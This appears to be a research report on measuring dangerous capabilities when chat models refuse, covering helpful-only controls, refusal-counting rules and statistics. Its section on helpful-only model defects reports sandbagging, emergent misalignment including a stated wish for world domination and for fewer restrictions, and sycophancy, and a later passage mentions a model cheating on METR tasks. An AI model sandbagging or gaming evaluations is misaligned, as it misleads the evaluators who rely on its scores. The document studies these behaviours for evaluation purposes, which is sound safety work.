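Average capability scores across six ordinary tests changed little, ranging from 53.3% to 54.1% for the three Llama versions and from 46.2% to 47.7% for the three Mistral versions. Scores on individual tests varied more. On MMLU, dropping the stock refusal lowered Llama's score from 52.3% to 46.5% but raised Mistral's from 46.6% to 50.9%. Opposite changes of this size suggest unstable training runs or answer formats more than a consistent effect on knowledge. A with-and-without comparison therefore needs several runs of each version before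 a gap of a few points can be interpreted.

### Why developers have to make a helpful-only model

When a developer mixes refusal training into every stage of post-training, the base model is the only checkpoint without it, so the developer has to train a separate helpful-only model.

Bowen and colleagues set two conditions for a helpful-only model. It shouldn't refuse anything, and it should be at least as capable as the chat model on subjects where the chat model doesn't refuse either. Testers can check the second condition without using dangerous material. If a helpful-only model scores 70% on harmless chemistry and the chat model scores 80%, something other than refusals explains the gap, and the helpful-only model's score on hazardous chemistry is probably too low as well.

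### What goes wrong in helpful-only models

In June 2026, researchers published tests of existing helpful-only models. The models included Jinx, a public model built from Qwen3 32B, and unreleased versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. All had defects, though not the same ones, and some of the defects would distort a capability score.

The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often declined harmful requests, and the helpful-only Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. Suppose a model would score 80% on a test if it never refused, but the chat version scores 60% because it refuses a quarter of the questions. A helpful-only version that still refuses a tenth would score 72%. Refusal training would then seem to lower the score by 12 points when it actually lowers it by 20. Testers can correct for this if they count refusals in the helpful-only model as carefully as in the chat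 model.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to correct for because there are no refusals to count. In one test, the models had to solve simple arithmetic problems after reading that a high score would interfere with a goal in their instructions. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than the ordinary version. In its written reasoning, the ordinary model often identified the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only model put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy.

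If the helpful-only model in the example above answered every question but deliberately gave wrong answers to a tenth of those it could solve, it would again score 72%. The chat model gets 80% of its answered questions right, so the earlier formula would put the real loss at 72 − 80 = −8 points. A negative loss is a warning sign because it can mean that the helpful-only model is performing below its ability, though it can also mean that the chat model refused mostly hard questions.

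Some models misbehaved far beyond the requests they had learned to answer, a pattern known as emergent misalignment. Jinx suggested dangerous or criminal actions to users and expressed a wish for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 misbehaved in this way much less often, usually by expressing a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help more. Such misbehavior may not affect scores on a multiple-choice exam, but on a longer task, a model that gives harmful advice where the user needs correct advice could fail for reasons unrelated to skill. Its behavior would also be poor evidence of how the chat model behaves when it has freedom to act.

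Most of the models also agreed with users who described delusions. An evaluator who asks such a model to find the error in a faulty laboratory plan may get praise for the plan instead, which would make the model look less capable. If the evaluator suggests an answer that is right, the same tendency to agree would make the model look more capable. Questions that don't suggest an answer reduce both errors.

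When the user asked about a harmful answer that Jinx or the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 had given, the model often expressed regret and disowned the answer. This hardly matters on single-question tests, but in a 20-step task, a model that disowns its earlier work could stop halfway, and a grader would record a failure.

Most of the models also kept helping with harmful requests when instructed to refuse, although they could follow other instructions. This doesn't lower a capability score directly, but it means testers can't measure the effect of refusals by switching them on and off with instructions, which would leave the weights unchanged. That method worked with ordinary chat models in the experiment that planted refusals of mathematics and biology.

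Finally, a model can stop refusing without giving the answer the tester wants. Qwen's developers train it to avoid topics that are politically sensitive in China. In its reasoning mode, Jinx refused 5% of questions on such topics and answered another 50% in line with the Chinese government's position. Counting only refusals would therefore make Jinx look nearly free of the original training, even though most of that training's effect on the content of its answers could remain.

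### Training a better helpful-only model

The researchers couldn't determine what caused these defects because the developers hadn't published how they trained the models. So the researchers trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on harmful requests with compliant answers, plus mathematics problems to maintain general ability. This simple recipe reproduced many of the same defects, and the misalignment generally grew as training went on.

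A control experiment suggests that the compliant answers were the cause. When the researchers replaced them with the same amount of harmless data, the models didn't become egregiously misaligned. They also didn't become helpful-only, since they still rarely complied with harmful requests.

Starting from a base model didn't solve the problem either. The researchers tuned several open base models only on harmless mathematics conversations. The models learned to follow instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests, though no training example had taught them to. For those models, leaving refusals out of the post-training data doesn't produce a control that never refuses. Also training on compliant answers to harmful requests removed more refusals, but it often caused more misalignment than the same training did in a finished chat model.

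Teaching the model a consistent character worked better. The researchers wrote a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, including that it should follow an instruction to refuse. They added conversations about this document to both stages of training, and a judge model rewarded answers that fitted it. In another version, they also trained the model on synthetic documents based on the description. Both versions still complied with harmful requests, but they were less misaligned, expressed less regret and were easier to steer. This is fairly strong evidence that removing refusals doesn't have to cause these defects.

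The models still often agreed with deluded users, and they misbehaved more when they answered without reasoning first. The versions trained on synthetic documents described themselves most consistently, but they also sandbagged significantly more than the others, sometimes even when a high score would not threaten any goal in their instructions. The version trained without those documents may therefore be the better control for a capability test, even though it describes itself less consistently.

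Anti-refusal training could also teach the model some of the subject being tested, if the compliant answers contain correct technical detail about it. The model's score would then exceed what the chat model could reach without refusals. These experiments didn't measure this possible bias. Developers can limit the risk by choosing harmful requests from subjects that the capability test doesn't cover.

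### Reporting results before and after mitigation

Bowen and colleagues propose that developers tell approved government bodies what dangerous capabilities their models have before and after mitigation (safety measures such as refusal training and filters). They also propose that developers use standard methods and meet a minimum standard for public disclosure. If full results are too sensitive to publish, a company could say only whether the model crossed a set threshold and give the details to a government institute.

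Having both results also helps with decisions about models that don't refuse. A model that complies with every dangerous request may be safe to release if it has no dangerous capability, but its developer needs better safeguards before the next, more capable model. If a compliant model does have the capability, Bowen's team would hold back any release until the safeguards improve.

Their 2025 survey of published evaluations found few that reported both results. OpenAI's report on o1 compared versions before and after mitigation. Google gave results for Gemini 1.5 only after mitigation, and said refusals had become more frequent without saying how frequent. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but didn't report how often those versions refused or how the released versions performed. Outside evaluators, including METR and the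 UK's AI Safety Institute, mostly tested the released models.

The law didn't require the comparison either. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care but didn't mention results before and after mitigation. The second draft of the European Union's Code of Practice called for estimates of a model's risk with and without its safeguards, although Bowen and colleagues warned that later drafts might drop this.

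A helpful-only model is expensive to make well, and it gives thieves another set of weights to steal, one without refusals. Publishing its exact scores could also help attackers identify which chat models are worth the effort of breaking. Developers could avoid this by reporting the scores to governments in confidence, but the weights could still be stolen, so they would need at least as much protection as those of the chat model.

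The more serious difficulty is that different companies' helpful-only models may not be comparable. One company's model might refuse 1% of the test questions and another's 20%, and either might sandbag. Two scores labeled "before mitigation" would then measure different things. This can happen even within one company. In the 2026 tests, the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 refused harmful requests that the helpful-only Sonnet 4 answered. A useful report would therefore give the helpful-only model's refusal count, compare its scores on harmless subjects with the chat model's, and explain how the developer removed the refusals.

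### What the base model still adds

With a good helpful-only model, a tester can estimate the total effect of refusal training without the base model. The base model is still useful as a check, because it never went through the training that gives helpful-only models their defects. If a well-prompted base model scores 70% on a hazardous test and the helpful-only model scores 55%, the helpful-only model either is withholding answers or lost some capability in post-training. Without the base score, the tester might accept 55% as the model's limit.

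A gap in the other direction needs more careful interpretation. If the helpful-only model scores 85% and the base model 70%, the extra 15 points may come from ordinary post-training, a prompt poorly suited to the base model, or hazardous material in the anti-refusal data. As in the earlier three-case example, the base score helps describe the rest of post-training, which matters to anyone deciding whether to release the base weights separately.

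The base model can also help locate the source of refusals that remain in the helpful-only model. If the base model already declines a type of question, removing refusals from the post-training data may not stop the helpful-only model from declining it too. If the base model answers and the helpful-only model declines, the refusals came from post-training, and the developer can look for them in the data.

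### What outsiders can test

When a base model is public, outsiders can build the twice-trained control themselves. Instruction tuning for Tülu 3 took six hours on 32 GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 50 hours on 64 GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model. Ko's team used eight GPUs for its 8-billion-parameter models. A university laboratory could run these experiments at the smaller size, but they measure the effect of public refusal data, and the developer's own chat model may have been trained very differently.

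If only the chat model's weights are public, as with Qwen3 32B, outsiders can still read the probabilities it gives to possible answers and compare them with what it writes. They can also give it harmless questions that require the same skill as the hazardous ones, though these don't test knowledge of hazardous facts.

Outsiders who can reach a model only through an interface can count refusals, measure accuracy on the questions it answers, and ask the same harmless questions. They can't tell whether the model would have answered the refused questions correctly, and a filter outside the weights may have produced some of the refusals. To learn more, they need the developer to run their questions on a helpful-only model and return the scores and the number of refusals.

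## How should refused answers be counted and the scores compared?

A refusal gives the grader nothing to mark, so the tester has to decide what it is worth. Suppose a chat model faces 200 questions, refuses 60 and gets 98 of the other 140 right. Its score depends on the rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count refusals as wrong | 98 / 200 | 49% |
| Leave refused questions out | 98 / 140 | 70% |
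| Count refusals as right | (98 + 60) / 200 | 79% |

### What each rule measures

Counting refusals as wrong measures how many correct answers a user gets, which suits a test of usefulness. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, uses this rule so that a model can't raise its accuracy by skipping hard questions. On a test of dangerous knowledge, the same rule scores a model that knows the answers but refuses to give them as if it didn't know them.

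Excluding refusals measures how often a model is right when it answers, but each model is then scored on a slightly different set of questions. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the original 70-billion-parameter Llama refused hundreds more medical questions than the version trained to sound warm, and a version trained to sound cold refused the most, 710 of 14,000. The researchers dropped these refusals before comparing the versions, but on a disinformation task they counted refusals as correct, presumably because declining to repeat a falsehood is an acceptable response.

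Testers can check whether the way they count refusals affects the conclusion. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, excludes refusals, then repeats the analysis after replacing each refusal with the most common answer to that question.

The 49% and 79% are also the lowest and highest scores the chat model could have got if it had tried all 200 questions. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the general form of these limits for any survey or experiment with missing results. Applied to refusals, it reads:

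accuracy × A ≤ score without refusals ≤ accuracy × A + (1 − A)

A is again the share of questions the model answers, and accuracy is the share of those it gets right. The gap between the limits equals the share it refuses, which is 30 points in the example. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't narrow the gap, because the model would refuse 30% of those too.

The tester can narrow the range by making an assumption about the refused questions, but the narrower range is only as believable as that assumption. For example, if each question has four options, the tester might assume that the chat model would do at least as well on the 60 refused questions as random guessing, which gets 15 right on average. The lower limit then rises to 113 of 200, or 56.5%.

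The choice of rule can matter far more than it does here. METR faced a similar choice when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some of METR's tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. R&D World reports an estimate of 11.3 hours with the cheating attempts counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and over 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

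### Filling in the refused questions

A base model that answers all 200 questions can show whether the chat model refused the hard ones. Suppose it gets these results:

| | 140 questions the chat model answered | 60 questions the chat model refused | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100 right (71%) | 24 right (40%) | 124 right (62%) |
| Chat model | 98 right (70%) | no answers | 98 right (49%) |

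The base model scores slightly higher than the chat model on the 140 questions that both answered. If the tester leaves refusals out, the chat model scores 70% against the base model's 62%. Post-training then seems to have added eight points, but only because the chat model refused harder questions.

To correct for this, the tester can assume that the chat model would have answered the refused questions correctly as often as the base model did. The chat model then gets 98 + 24 = 122 questions right, or 61%, almost the same as the base model's 62%. By this estimate, counting refusals as wrong lowered the chat model's score by 12 points, and leaving them out overstated it by nine.

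The calculation assumes that the chat model would have done as well as the base model on the questions it refused. Their similar results on the other 140 questions make this plausible but don't prove it, since post-training could have affected performance on the two groups of questions differently. The base model must also have been given a good prompt and made a real attempt at the 60 questions. If it refused some of them, 24 is too low. A sound helpful-only model would be a better source for the missing answers.

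Quoting 70% as the chat model's capability requires the stronger assumption that its refusals were unrelated to whether it would have answered correctly. Statisticians call this "missing at random". *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. Leaving refusals out can understate what a model knows as well as overstate it. In the survey study by Zahraei and colleagues, it would have understated it, because the models' hidden answers to refused questions were slightly more accurate than the answers they gave to other questions.

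### OpenAI's upper bound

In its tests of biological risk, OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get "a conservative upper bound on performance" (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), meaning an estimate that errs towards overstating the danger. It identifies refusals with probes, which are usually small classifiers that read a model's internal activity.

OpenAI uses four of the tests to help judge whether a model could meaningfully assist novices with known biological threats. For each, it set an indicative threshold based on how well experts did. The table also includes a score that leaves out refused questions. This score is calculated from the two published scores, which differ by the share of questions refused.

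| Test | Questions | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (published lab methods) | 108 | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished lab methods) | 156 | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On three of the four tests, Astra falls on the same side of the threshold at both limits. It is above the threshold on virology and TroubleshootingBench even if every refusal is counted as wrong, and below it on ProtocolQA even if every refusal is counted as right. Only the tacit-knowledge result depends on how refusals are counted. The scores on that test correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong answers and 16 refusals, so Astra would need to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right to reach the threshold.

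The upper bound is much less useful for comparing models. It equals 100% minus the share of wrong answers, so it rises whenever a refusal replaces a wrong answer, and a model that refused everything would get 100%. Suppose two models could each solve 120 of 200 questions. One tries them all and scores 60%. The other refuses 60 questions at random and gets 84 of the remaining 140 right, so its upper bound is (84 + 60) / 200 = 72%.

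Something similar may have happened on the tacit-knowledge test. GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 65% with refusals counted as wrong and 83.8% with them counted as right. Astra scored slightly lower on the first measure, at 63.3%, but six points higher on the second. Astra may also be slightly more capable, since it leads by about six points with refusals left out, but that lead could come from refusing harder questions. OpenAI notes that Astra refused notably more on some of these tests than earlier models did, and attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training.

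Counting refusals differently for different models makes the comparison worse. In its earlier card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted GPT-5.4's raw score on this test beside the adjusted scores of newer models, and explained the difference in the text. GPT-5.6 Terra leads GPT-5.4 by 0.3 points when refusals are counted as right for both, but by 19 points on the chart.

Astra's card also includes results that leave refusals out. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a pre-release version this way and reported 57.8% on its Virology Capabilities Test. That figure shouldn't be compared with the 63.1% in the table. OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only version for tests of more advanced biological capabilities, which Astra's training often teaches it to refuse.

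OpenAI's figure is an upper bound only with respect to refusals. Better prompts or further training might improve the answers Astra did give, and OpenAI describes its evaluations in general as a lower bound on what the model could do. The bound also fails if the probes miss refusals.

### Detecting refusals

A tester who counts refusals as wrong doesn't need to identify them, because a refusal fails the test anyway. Under the other two rules, failing to identify a refusal changes the score.

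Searching for stock phrases is easy but can miss refusals in unusual wording. Suppose a search finds only 34 of the 60 refusals in the worked example, and the tester counts the other 26 as wrong answers. The score with refusals left out would fall from 70% to 59% (98/166), and the supposed upper bound would fall from 79% to 66%.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two refusal detectors with human labels on replies to the 450 prompts in XSTest. Phrase matching matched the human labels on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a model trained to classify replies, matched them on 96.3%. These figures cover only replies on which the annotators agreed, so both detectors probably do worse on ambiguous replies.

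A phrase search can also flag real answers as refusals. The list in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* includes "I do not have", which could appear in a medical answer that quotes a patient saying "I do not have a fever".

A language model used as a judge can consider the whole reply. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), such a judge agreed with the human labels on whether the model had complied in 95 of 100 cases. But judges can misclassify cautious answers as refusals. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) tested a detector that combines keywords with a model judge. It flagged 43 of 100 replies as declining to answer, while most human annotators flagged only 33, with 13 false alarms and three missed cases. Most of the false alarms were hedged replies, including some that explained at length why the information was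 insufficient but then gave a definite answer. Checking for a final answer first would prevent some of these errors.

Judges also seem better at recognising a refusal than at assessing what a reply contains. *Blind Refusal* (2026) studies requests for help getting around unjust or absurd rules. Its judge agreed closely with human reviewers on whether a reply helped, deflected or refused. It was less reliable on whether the reply engaged with the user's reasons or contained harm, and it found both more often than the reviewers.

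Written instructions help with borderline replies. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a judge instructed to count a reply as a refusal if it contained only warnings, or if it stayed on topic but left out the details the user could act on. A request for missing information counted as ambiguous. These rules would catch many vague answers that a phrase search misses.

Base and chat models word their refusals differently, so people should check the judge's labels on a sample of replies from each. If the judge misses half of the base model's refusals but few of the chat model's, its errors will look like an effect of post-training.

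Scoring one model by log-likelihood and the other by its written answers creates a similar problem. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the option with the highest first-token probability often differs from the answer a chat model writes. On sensitive survey questions, refusals were a major cause of this mismatch, and the smallest Llama 2 chat model refused more than half of the questions. A tester should score both models the same way, and can then repeat the comparison with the other method.

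### Failed attempts and broken answers

A model can also fail at a dangerous task without refusing, because it lacks the skill. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models 631 requests to design toxic proteins. They counted a reply as harmful only if the model complied and software classified the protein sequence as both biologically plausible and probably toxic. No laboratory tested the proteins, so the harm rate is only a rough indicator of capability.

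Nine of the 27 models that refused fewer than half of the requests had harm rates below 5%. Quan and colleagues attribute these low rates to limited biological capability, but a reader who saw only the harm rates might think the models had good safety training.

Models with similar harm rates can also differ in skill. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 24.1% and refused 42.3% of the requests, while DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 24.4% and refused none. Excluding refusals raises GPT-5.2's rate to about 42%, so it was probably the more capable model on this test, unless it mainly refused the requests it would have failed.

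An incoherent answer is even harder to classify. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on harmless tasks and then gave them 1,840 unsafe requests. Models fine-tuned on ARC, a science test with single-letter answers, often answered the unsafe requests with a letter too.

Single-letter answers are no use to an attacker, but Llama Guard, a model that checks text for harmful content, marked many of them unsafe. It flagged 27.0% of Qwen 4B's replies before fine-tuning and 48.7% of replies from the version that scored best on ARC. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judge counted a lack of capability as a lack of safety. A judge that checks only whether the reply fulfils the request would probably make the opposite mistake and count the same letter as safe behaviour.

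Judges of compliance and judges of harmfulness can disagree even on coherent answers. In models fine-tuned on general instructions, a compliance judge usually flagged more replies than Llama Guard did, because a model can answer an unsafe request without saying anything harmful. For the smallest model, harmful replies became rarer during training while compliance rose.

The team recommends reporting the perplexity of the replies alongside any safety score. They measured it with GPT-2, an older language model, which gives garbled text a high perplexity. This measure is especially relevant to base models, whose replies often drift off topic. A tester should count unreadable replies separately from refusals and real attempts. Otherwise, the rule that counts refusals as right could give a base model credit for nonsense.

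### Comparing sensitive and harmless questions

Even perfect refusal counts don't remove the effect of the rest of post-training. If no helpful-only model is available, a tester can estimate that effect from harmless questions that require similar skills:

effect of refusal training = (chat − base on sensitive questions) − (chat − base on harmless questions)

Here the tester counts refusals as wrong. Suppose both models take two chemistry tests, one on hazardous substances and one on ordinary ones:

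| | Base model | Chat model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous chemistry | 50% | 35% | −15 points |
| Ordinary chemistry | 60% | 75% | +15 points |

The estimate is −15 − 15 = −30 points. Without refusal training, the hazardous score should have risen by 15 points to 65%, but it was 35%.

The method assumes that the rest of post-training would have changed both scores by the same number of points. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences and use it to study new policies. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* calls their version of the assumption, known as parallel trends, questionable.

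The method would fail here if the post-training data contained many ordinary chemistry exercises but little about hazardous substances. The rest of post-training might then have raised the hazardous score by only five points, to 55%. Refusal training would have lowered that score by 20 points, and the method would overstate the effect by 10 points.

Training can affect even closely related subjects differently. SecureBio tested two chat models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. With refusals left out, Astra scored 65.9% on a test about human pathogens, almost the same as Sol's 66.5%, but 61.6% on World-Class Bio, another biology test, six points below Sol. If the gap between two chat models can vary this much across biology tests, the gap between a base and a chat model may vary even more.

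The harmless questions also have to be ones the chat model doesn't refuse. If it refuses some because they contain alarming words, its harmless score will be too low, and the calculation will understate the effect of refusal training. A harmless test on which the base model already scores 95% is also a problem, because post-training can raise that score by only five points.

The assumption is more credible when the two sets of questions are closely matched. Zahraei and colleagues compared refusal rates on 29 sensitive and 47 benign questions, but the benign ones cover topics like the importance of family, so the sets differ in more than sensitivity. Nikolić's team reworded mathematics problems but kept the numbers and logic the same, which gives a much closer match. When the answer itself is dangerous, the tester can at least match the subject, difficulty and format. The tester can also check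 the assumption by applying the formula to two different harmless sets. If the result is far from zero, the rest of post-training doesn't affect all subjects equally.

### How large does a gap have to be?

Because both models answer the same questions, a tester can compare them question by question. Suppose two models take a 200-question test with these results:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
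|---|---|---|
| First model right | 90 | 30 |
| First model wrong | 20 | 60 |

The first model scores 60% and the second 55%. Only the 50 questions on which they differ affect the gap. If b is the number that only the first model gets right, c the number that only the second gets right, and n the total, then

gap = (b − c) / n = (30 − 20) / 200 = 5 points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √49.5 / 200 ≈ 3.5 points

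Two standard errors on either side of the five-point gap gives a range of about −2 to 12 points, so the result is compatible with no difference. Treating the scores as coming from separate sets of questions would raise the standard error to 4.9 points, because it ignores that both models tend to find the same questions hard. With the same pattern of answers, a five-point gap would reach two standard errors at about 400 questions.

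The comparison of sensitive and harmless questions subtracts one gap from another, so it has more error than either gap alone. If each gap has a standard error of 3.5 points and the sets are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. That is small enough for a 30-point effect to be clear, but not a 5-point one.

Questions that share material provide less information than the same number of independent questions. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions based on 52 laboratory protocols, three for each. A model that misunderstands a protocol may get all three of its questions wrong. The tester can allow for this by first calculating the score gap for each protocol, then basing the standard error on those 52 gaps.

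### Reading the pattern of results

The table applies when the gaps are larger than chance would explain and the tester has prompted both models with equal effort. Several patterns can occur in the same comparison.

| Pattern of results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The chat model scores lower on sensitive questions and refuses many of them, but matches the base model on the ones it answers | Masking, if the base model also does well on the refused questions |
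| The chat model attempts the questions but gets fewer right than the base model, even with better prompts and a little practice in the format | Real loss |
| The base model's score rises sharply with solved examples, lenient answer extraction or a few more attempts | Weak elicitation of the base model |
| The chat model scores higher on the same questions, and the base model doesn't catch up with good prompts and many attempts | Added capability |
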